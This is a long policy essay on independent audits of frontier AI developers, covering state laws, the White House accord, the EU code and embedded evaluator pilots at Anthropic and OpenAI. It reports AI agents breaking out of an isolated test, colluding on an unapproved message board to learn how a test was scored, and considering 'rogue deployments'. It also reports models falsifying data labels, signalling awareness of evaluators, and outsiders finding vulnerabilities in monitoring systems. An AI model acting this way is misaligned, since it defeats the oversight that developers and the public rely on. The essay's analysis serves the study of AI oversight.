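Brundage and colleagues intend only AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits to deal with deliberate deception. Suppose an auditor working at a lower level finds that the threshold was 0.5 on every route she checked. She should report how she obtained the list of routes and state that her conclusion assumes nobody deliberately left one out.

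## What do laws and official commitments require?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire one by 31 December 2026, and under an EU code of practice, outsiders test models before release. None of these gives an auditor all the rights she needs to check whether the chatbot company's pathogen classifier ran on every route to its model.

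### Whom and what the Illinois act covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third-party auditor each year. The term covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

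The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which requires the company to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, to publicly justify any material change to it within 30 days, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. Because the company must follow the framework as well as publish it, the auditor has to examine operating controls and decision rules. She also has to look beyond the public product.

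The framework has to cover only catastrophic risks. The act defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The pathogen classifier is therefore within the audit's scope, but a filter for bad financial advice is not. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section, so the auditor needn't check whether the company met it.

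The act doesn't limit how many harmful requests a filter may miss. Suppose the chatbot company promises in its framework that its classifier will catch 95 per cent of them, and the risk committee lowers the target to 80 per cent. The company would probably have to publish the new target and its reasons. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the reasons could stay in the committee's minutes. But if the company promises only "appropriate classifiers" in its framework and the 95 per cent target is in an internal policy, the committee can change the target without telling the public, and the auditor may still find that the company complied. Companies have some reason to prefer the vaguer wording, because under the act Illinois can fine a company for breaking its own framework.

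### Access to "all materials reasonably necessary"

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the act. That right should cover change histories and exception records, but the act grants few of the other access rights an auditor needs.

| Right | What the Illinois act provides |
|---|---|
| To read records | Yes, where "reasonably necessary" |
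| To test the live system | No mention |
| To vary controls or switch them off | No mention |
| To interview staff | No mention |
| To choose samples | No mention |
| To return after a change | Only at the next yearly audit |
| To publish | The company publishes the report, after redacting it |

An auditor could argue that the act implies broader access than it states. Her report must include "a detailed assessment" of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry them out, which she can hardly judge without talking to people there. The company could reply that a running classifier isn't "material", and the act doesn't specify who would settle the dispute. A careful auditor will write the missing access rights into her contract before she starts.

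The act also protects employees responsible for addressing catastrophic risk when they report dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It doesn't list external auditors among these recipients, so an employee who told an auditor that the team closes flagged cases without reading them would have to rely on other laws for protection.

To protect trade secrets, security or public safety, the company may require the auditor to work on its premises, keep what she sees confidential, and limit her notes and copies. The limits on notes could undermine the audit, because professional standards generally require auditors to document their work well enough for an experienced outsider to understand what they did and why they reached their conclusion. An auditor who reads 300 flagged cases but can't write down which ones will struggle to meet that requirement. The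 Illinois General Assembly evidently expected auditors to keep working papers, because it exempted from public-records requests any that reach the state. The auditor could keep her papers in a locked room at the company and hold the key.

### What are "generally accepted auditing standards"?

The act requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In US accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the AICPA's rules for auditing financial statements. The act doesn't specify whether the phrase refers to those rules, and no equivalent set exists for frontier AI.

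Some of the accountants' rules still apply well enough, such as those on planning, evidence and documentation. The closest fit is probably the standards for subjects other than past financial information, such as the IAASB's ISAE 3000 or the AICPA's rules for SOC 2 reports. These cover how to plan an engagement and support a conclusion, but not which attacks to try on a pathogen classifier or how well it must perform.

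The act leaves the verdict similarly open to interpretation. The auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations", but the act defines neither term. Suppose the framework promises that staff will review flagged cases within 24 hours, and they do so for 8,910 of 9,000. One auditor might call that substantial compliance. Another might report a material deviation because one of the 90 late cases was a credible request for help with a weapon. The act also doesn't say whether the auditor should give limited or reasonable assurance.

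It does require the auditor to describe her methods and the kind of information she reviewed. If she does this properly, readers can judge how deep the audit went and could place it roughly on the AAL scale of Brundage and colleagues.

The rules on who may conduct the audit are more specific. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, so an accounting firm can qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would surely count, but a firm that also advises the developer on its safeguards might argue that its advisory fees don't. The developer chooses the auditor and may keep the same one indefinitely.

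### Who reads the Illinois report, and who enforces it

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. But the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company could hire one in January 2028 and have nothing to publish for a long time.

The company may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The act gives the auditor no say in what the company redacts, whereas Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to state whether redactions affected their conclusions. Officials who ask for the report also get it "with redactions". Another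 provision exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators apparently thought officials might obtain one. However, the audit provisions give officials no right to demand an unredacted report.

A company that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. That amount is also about the lowest price Brundage and colleagues expected for an AAL-2 audit. The fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for a thorough audit, although the company could lose customers if it were sued for refusing one.

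### A threshold that leading models can stay under

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

This doesn't necessarily exempt Anthropic, because one model above the threshold is enough to make a company with its revenue a large frontier developer. But the act requires a framework only for the company's "frontier models", which it defines by the same number of operations. An auditor could therefore examine an older, larger model and leave out a more capable one that took less computing to train. Companies can still choose to include models below the threshold in their frameworks.

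The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. For example, a model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train and 4 × 10²⁵ to refine would be covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The definition doesn't mention computing used to generate training data with another model, so two companies could count similar projects differently. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders can't reliably work out which models the act covers, so the auditor should ask for the company's calculation before accepting its list.

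From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. A company that decides it is below the threshold won't appear on the list. The agency must report on the act every year from 2029 and may recommend changes. These reports would be an obvious occasion to reconsider a threshold based on computing.

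### California and Virginia begin with the auditors

Of the three states that passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, only Illinois requires developers to hire one. The other two are working out who should be allowed to audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigned for such laws, and its experts testified on the California bills and commented on the wording of the Illinois bill.

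California passed two complementary bills. SB 813 asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups, which will set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent verification organizations and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

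These laws could supply some of what the Illinois act lacks. If California's working groups agree on how an auditor should test a safety classifier, an auditor in Illinois could cite their standard as a "best practice". Because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, an auditor who visits them for the Illinois audit would probably need to be on California's registry. Registration alone won't improve audits much, since its effect on quality depends on what the state requires of registered auditors.

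California had already passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, while giving government bodies powers to verify their claims. SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The two 2026 laws begin to do this.

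There is no federal equivalent. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress is at an impasse and President Trump opposes legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological advances had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

The Illinois act lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state designates it as substantially equivalent. The federal text would have to require independent audits of both the company's risk assessments and its incident reporting. On incident reporting, this is more than the act requires of auditors.

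### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the president's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

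Each company commits itself to four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
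2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The third layer is close to a configuration audit, because it concerns operating effectiveness. But "as intended" means that the system is judged against the company's own intentions, so a classifier that meets the risk committee's lowered target of 80 per cent would pass.

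The accord says that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But it names only the board committee as a reader of the auditor's report, so customers may learn that an audit took place without learning what it found.

The signatories later agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Stan reports that each company is due to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

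This sequence lets a company hire its auditor a month before it has the standards she will audit against. She could use the time to learn how the company works and to warn it if a draft standard is too vague to audit. But the accord doesn't rule out her helping to write the standards, in which case she would later be judging her own work.

Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations.

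### What "independent" leaves out

Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't specify who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of auditors' work.

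Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from rules that favor accredited firms. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, also calls for rules under the accord and partly acknowledges that its author has a similar interest. It argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. But the objection doesn't depend on trusting either auditor, because anyone can check that the accord uses the word "independent" without explaining it.

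The signatories could have borrowed a definition from AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outsiders who work inside AI companies. More than 100 people had endorsed the letter eleven days before the signatories signed. Under its terms, a frontier AI company may not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator may not accept payment that depends on its findings. The ban on other business would exclude a firm that both advises a developer and audits it, a case the Illinois act leaves unclear. Under the letter, companies should also use several evaluators with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.

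Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came closest to answering this objection before it was raised, when he told reporters on the day of the signing that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. That is a fair defence of a short first document, especially as few firms have audited a frontier developer and a strict definition might exclude some of the best evaluators. It is less convincing now that the companies have set a date for hiring auditors, because the December commitments listed by Stan still don't say what makes an auditor independent.

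The companies could settle part of the question themselves by hiring auditors who meet the Illinois act's conditions on financial interests and fees. Companies above the act's thresholds will need such auditors in 2028 anyway.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it that year.

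Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test such models, in addition to their own testing. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill and adequate information security. They should get enough access, information and time to do the work. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without their permission.

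The code allows two exceptions. A developer can skip the external tests for a given risk if the new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it could also let a developer avoid the tests by offering terms no good evaluator would accept. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, should therefore look at the terms as well as the length of the search.

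After release, signatories should also give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The code asks the evaluators only to test models, not to inspect the company's approvals. The AI Act has no equivalent of the yearly independent audit that another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires of the largest online platforms.

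Developers report the results to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary where necessary. The Act's duties for new models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

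The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. This power is stronger than any in the Illinois act, but an evaluator hired by the developer can't use it to obtain records the developer withholds.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Trigger | Scope | Access | Who sees the report |
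|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue; audits from 2028 | Compliance with section 10, including the company's own framework; internal controls | "All materials reasonably necessary"; the company may limit notes and copies | The public and the state, both with redactions |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Offering or conducting an AI audit | Standards for auditors and a registry | None granted to auditors | No audit report required |
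| Virginia's HB 797 | None yet | A study of how to license auditors | None granted to auditors | No audit report required |
| White House accord | Signature, by six companies so far | Whether controls operate "as intended" | Not specified | A committee of the company's board |
| EU code of practice | Signature, for models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Tests of models for systemic risks | Adequate access to the model, information and time | The AI Office; a public summary where necessary |

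Suppose a signatory of both the accord and the EU code trains a new model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it in Europe and the United States in 2028. Under the code, outsiders should test the model unless an exception applies. Under the accord, an auditor should check the controls around it and report to the board. Illinois has the only regime that guarantees the public a copy of the auditor's report, even a redacted one, but it would not require the company's framework or yearly audit to cover this model.

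## What have outside assessors been allowed to see, and what did they find?

Until the autumn of 2026, most outside assessors got a model shortly before its release, tested it for a few days or weeks, and gave their results to the developer. Some now work in the developers' offices. Outsiders have studied safety classifiers, internal monitors and the reasoning in companies' risk reports, and found faults in all three. They have done much less to check who may change a setting or approve a release.

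### Government attacks on safeguards

The US and UK AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) each ran their own tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The tests covered the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. A safeguard test like this can show how often attacks get through, but the tester can run it without knowing how the safeguards work or who controls them.

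The institutes were given more access in 2025. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. OpenAI named both institutes among its testers, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how the institutes had attacked their safeguards. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its defences against biological misuse, model versions without some of the usual guardrails, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. The US institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic let the institutes test versions of its system ranging from unprotected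 to fully protected, described the design of its safeguards to them, and showed them its classifiers' scores. After one of the institutes' attacks succeeded, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching the single flaw.

This was unusually good access to the settings and design of a control. A tester who can see a classifier's score, and not only that it blocked her request, can tell whether the request was close to the threshold. However, both accounts come from the companies and concern how to defeat the safeguards. Neither describes the institutes checking who could change a threshold or whether the classifiers ran on every route to the model.

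### Reviews of the companies' own reasoning

In October 2025 METR tried a different kind of assessment, looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's argument that its models are safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk as very low but not negligible, and METR agreed.

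Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so METR could tell what the public would not see. METR also had a checklist of assurances from Anthropic but couldn't publish the answers. The checklist resembles the letter that managers sign for a financial auditor, but a financial auditor would also test the company's controls. METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and this kind of review would not work well against a developer that was trying to deceive the reviewer.

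OpenAI used a similar review for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify. The company had trained copies to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major labs could have repeated this, so outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method instead. Their advice led OpenAI to change the training process. The company published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

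The same post includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with assessors who test models before release. Some assessors had deep access. For GPT-5, for example, assessors in biology and cybersecurity tested versions with and without safety measures, and several others could read the model's reasoning. But assessors needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything, and the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract were confidential.

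OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. The contract excerpts are only illustrative, so some assessors may have negotiated better terms. Still, an assessor who had signed all the excerpted clauses would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers how the contract limited her report.

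Starting in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Because the employee attacked live controls rather than reviewing a document, METR didn't have to take Anthropic's word that they worked. The test covered only a subset of the systems, though, and three weeks of attacks can't establish how the monitoring had performed over the previous year.

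In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating AI research. In its next review, in May, METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR published its original review together with an updated one, which covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

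Outside review therefore seems to have improved a company's published reasoning, but the evidence behind that reasoning was harder to check. Anthropic relied heavily on internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how its staff used the models. The public report only summarised the results. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work with the company, but it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

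### Four companies in one report

The reviews of Anthropic's reports began with questions Anthropic had chosen to address. In May, METR released its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which it studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reached its own conclusions about them. METR wrote that the companies had given it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluators had received.

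METR's access included the companies' most capable internal models and information about how staff used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR wanted to know whether agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running without people knowing. It studied what the models could do, whether they might try to start one, and whether the companies' monitoring would stop them.

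METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' attempts to stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. This conclusion depends on the controls as well as the models, because the same agent has less opportunity at a company that watches it closely. But METR's overall conclusion covers four companies together, so a customer can't use it to judge whether any one company's monitoring is adequate.

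### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

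METR's investigation, which it called "brief", examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It is therefore better evidence of what they did than of how OpenAI had approved and checked the test environment. An auditor would also want to know who had designed the environment's isolation, whether anyone had tested it, and why OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning didn't run there.

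OpenAI mistakenly believed that its agents' environments were isolated from each other, much as Anthropic mistakenly believed that its test models couldn't reach the open internet. An auditor could have tested OpenAI's isolation beforehand by trying to pass a harmless message between two agents' environments. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed the problem.

Ordinary testing before release would have come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders usually receive the final version of the model, and the incident arose much earlier in development.

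An assessor may have too little time even when the final version is the right one to test. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Apollo Research had three days with a nearly finished version and could read its reasoning for only two. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also stated in 41 to 51 per cent of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo Research concluded that, given this awareness and the short time, the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

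Other assessments met similar difficulties. Apollo Research had declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier Gemini models, but Apollo Research was less confident in that result because Argon more often mentioned being tested. In one test, the model wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

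### Evaluators move into Anthropic's offices

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise the same day, a few weeks before the White House accord.

Anthropic's first announced partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work will include attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic hopes that embedded evaluators will also follow decisions about how it builds and deploys models, and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. That would be close to a configuration audit, but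 Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and had started discussions with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have workspace at Anthropic, company equipment and access to internal tools.

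METR publishes its own risk assessments, but Anthropic can remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Krywko reports that Amodei has said the company can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Anthropic explains that some information could help malicious people and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents embedded evaluators as a way around this problem, because they can examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions without revealing it.

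Evaluators' own security is also of some concern. METR disclosed in August that attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its internet-facing systems. METR believed the attackers did not reach any sensitive information. The incident is a fair argument for having METR work on Anthropic's equipment, but it has little bearing on what METR may publish.

Critics object to nearly every part of the arrangement. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that a developer which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be made for political and commercial reasons rather than technical ones. Both worry that evaluators who share an office and socialise with the developer's staff will find it hard to criticise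 them.

Chiodo also thinks the companies may offer the wrong kind of access. He argues that an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. In his view, an audit team also needs an expert for each role in the development team. Six people from METR would struggle to meet that standard at a company of Anthropic's size.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Gyges points out that bank supervisors have a regulator's authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw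 METR's access at any time.

The objection about authority seems the hardest to answer, because skill and candor would not let METR compel Anthropic to provide a record. The worry about friendship is also serious, but METR's first big report from this period provides some evidence against it.

### An assessment without most of its best evidence

On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

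Readers can't check most of what METR relied on. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

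Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how AI speeds up research at a leading company would be useful to its competitors, and helping them go faster might increase the danger that METR was assessing. But much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts could have helped interpret the evidence if they had been able to see it.

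An auditor of a governance configuration could reasonably expect fewer redactions. The date someone approved a new classifier threshold, or the number of flagged cases that staff reviewed late, wouldn't help a competitor train a better model. If a company claimed commercial secrecy for records like these, the auditor should ask for a specific explanation.

As part of the same work, METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold and that the report had understated how much research was accelerating.

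This is one of the few cases in which an outsider has publicly questioned how a company applied one of its own decision rules. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The filing doesn't establish that METR changed the company's mind, but METR was willing to contradict its host publicly.

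### Four pilots at OpenAI

In September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle is that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This is normal practice for software vulnerabilities, since an early report could help attackers. It is harder to justify for findings such as a missing approval, which nobody outside the company can exploit.

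In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reported on three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring misaligned behavior in its internal agents. The attacks revealed several new vulnerabilities, as METR's earlier trial at Anthropic had.

OpenAI announced a larger program on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have quite different tasks, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

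| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether they do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it | Selected models, training data and test results; records of changes to training; monitoring systems and the behavior they flagged; some researchers |
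| Goodfire | What a model's internal activity reveals about problems in training | Access for specialists who analyse the inside of models |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests and monitors may have missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

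Apollo Research has the largest pilot whose size is public, with six people for four months. That is about 100 person-weeks, compared with the three that METR's employee spent at Anthropic in March. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as subject to "scoped rules" and stresses the importance of Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Those conditions could have been confidential under the contract clauses that OpenAI published a year earlier.

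METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. A private report to OpenAI's engineers wouldn't count as an external audit.

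#### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve each of them and can screen for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce isn't accepting payment, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and supply the devices and workspace.

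Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee will receive the full version.

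The ban on publishing results about internal models is the more serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but if it finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in that model, it can't tell the public. The Hugging Face incident happened during OpenAI's own testing, not in a public product. The committee can still act on the findings, so the restriction harms outside oversight more than OpenAI's internal oversight.

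Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It regards the pilot as a first step and plans to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though the two sides haven't settled the details.

#### Talking to employees

Apollo Research may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, it has to involve OpenAI first, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

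The rule on publication is less restrictive than it appears, because a careful assessor would want to confirm a serious allegation anyway. If someone told her that staff rush reviews on Friday afternoons, she could check the claim against the times at which they closed cases, then publish the finding without OpenAI's agreement. But OpenAI decides whether she can see those times.

The approved list of employees is a bigger problem. The people most likely to know about a neglected control may not be on it, and someone who wants to report a problem privately may not come forward if the assessor has to tell OpenAI first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with employees help assessors find their blind spots. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's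 internal Slack messages.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, responded to criticism by saying that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

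Mowshowitz welcomes the program, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and thinks well of the assessors, but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise of employee-level access, although it may satisfy the weaker wording of the accord. That seems right, because an OpenAI employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking for permission. The comparison with Anthropic isn't entirely fair yet. METR has broader access there but couldn't publish most of its best evidence in its first major report, and it isn't yet clear from the OpenAI pilots how heavily OpenAI will redact.

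### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An assessor can have excellent access and still achieve little if the company ignores her. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence of how companies had responded to outside evaluations. Its first author, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote the paper that called black-box access insufficient.

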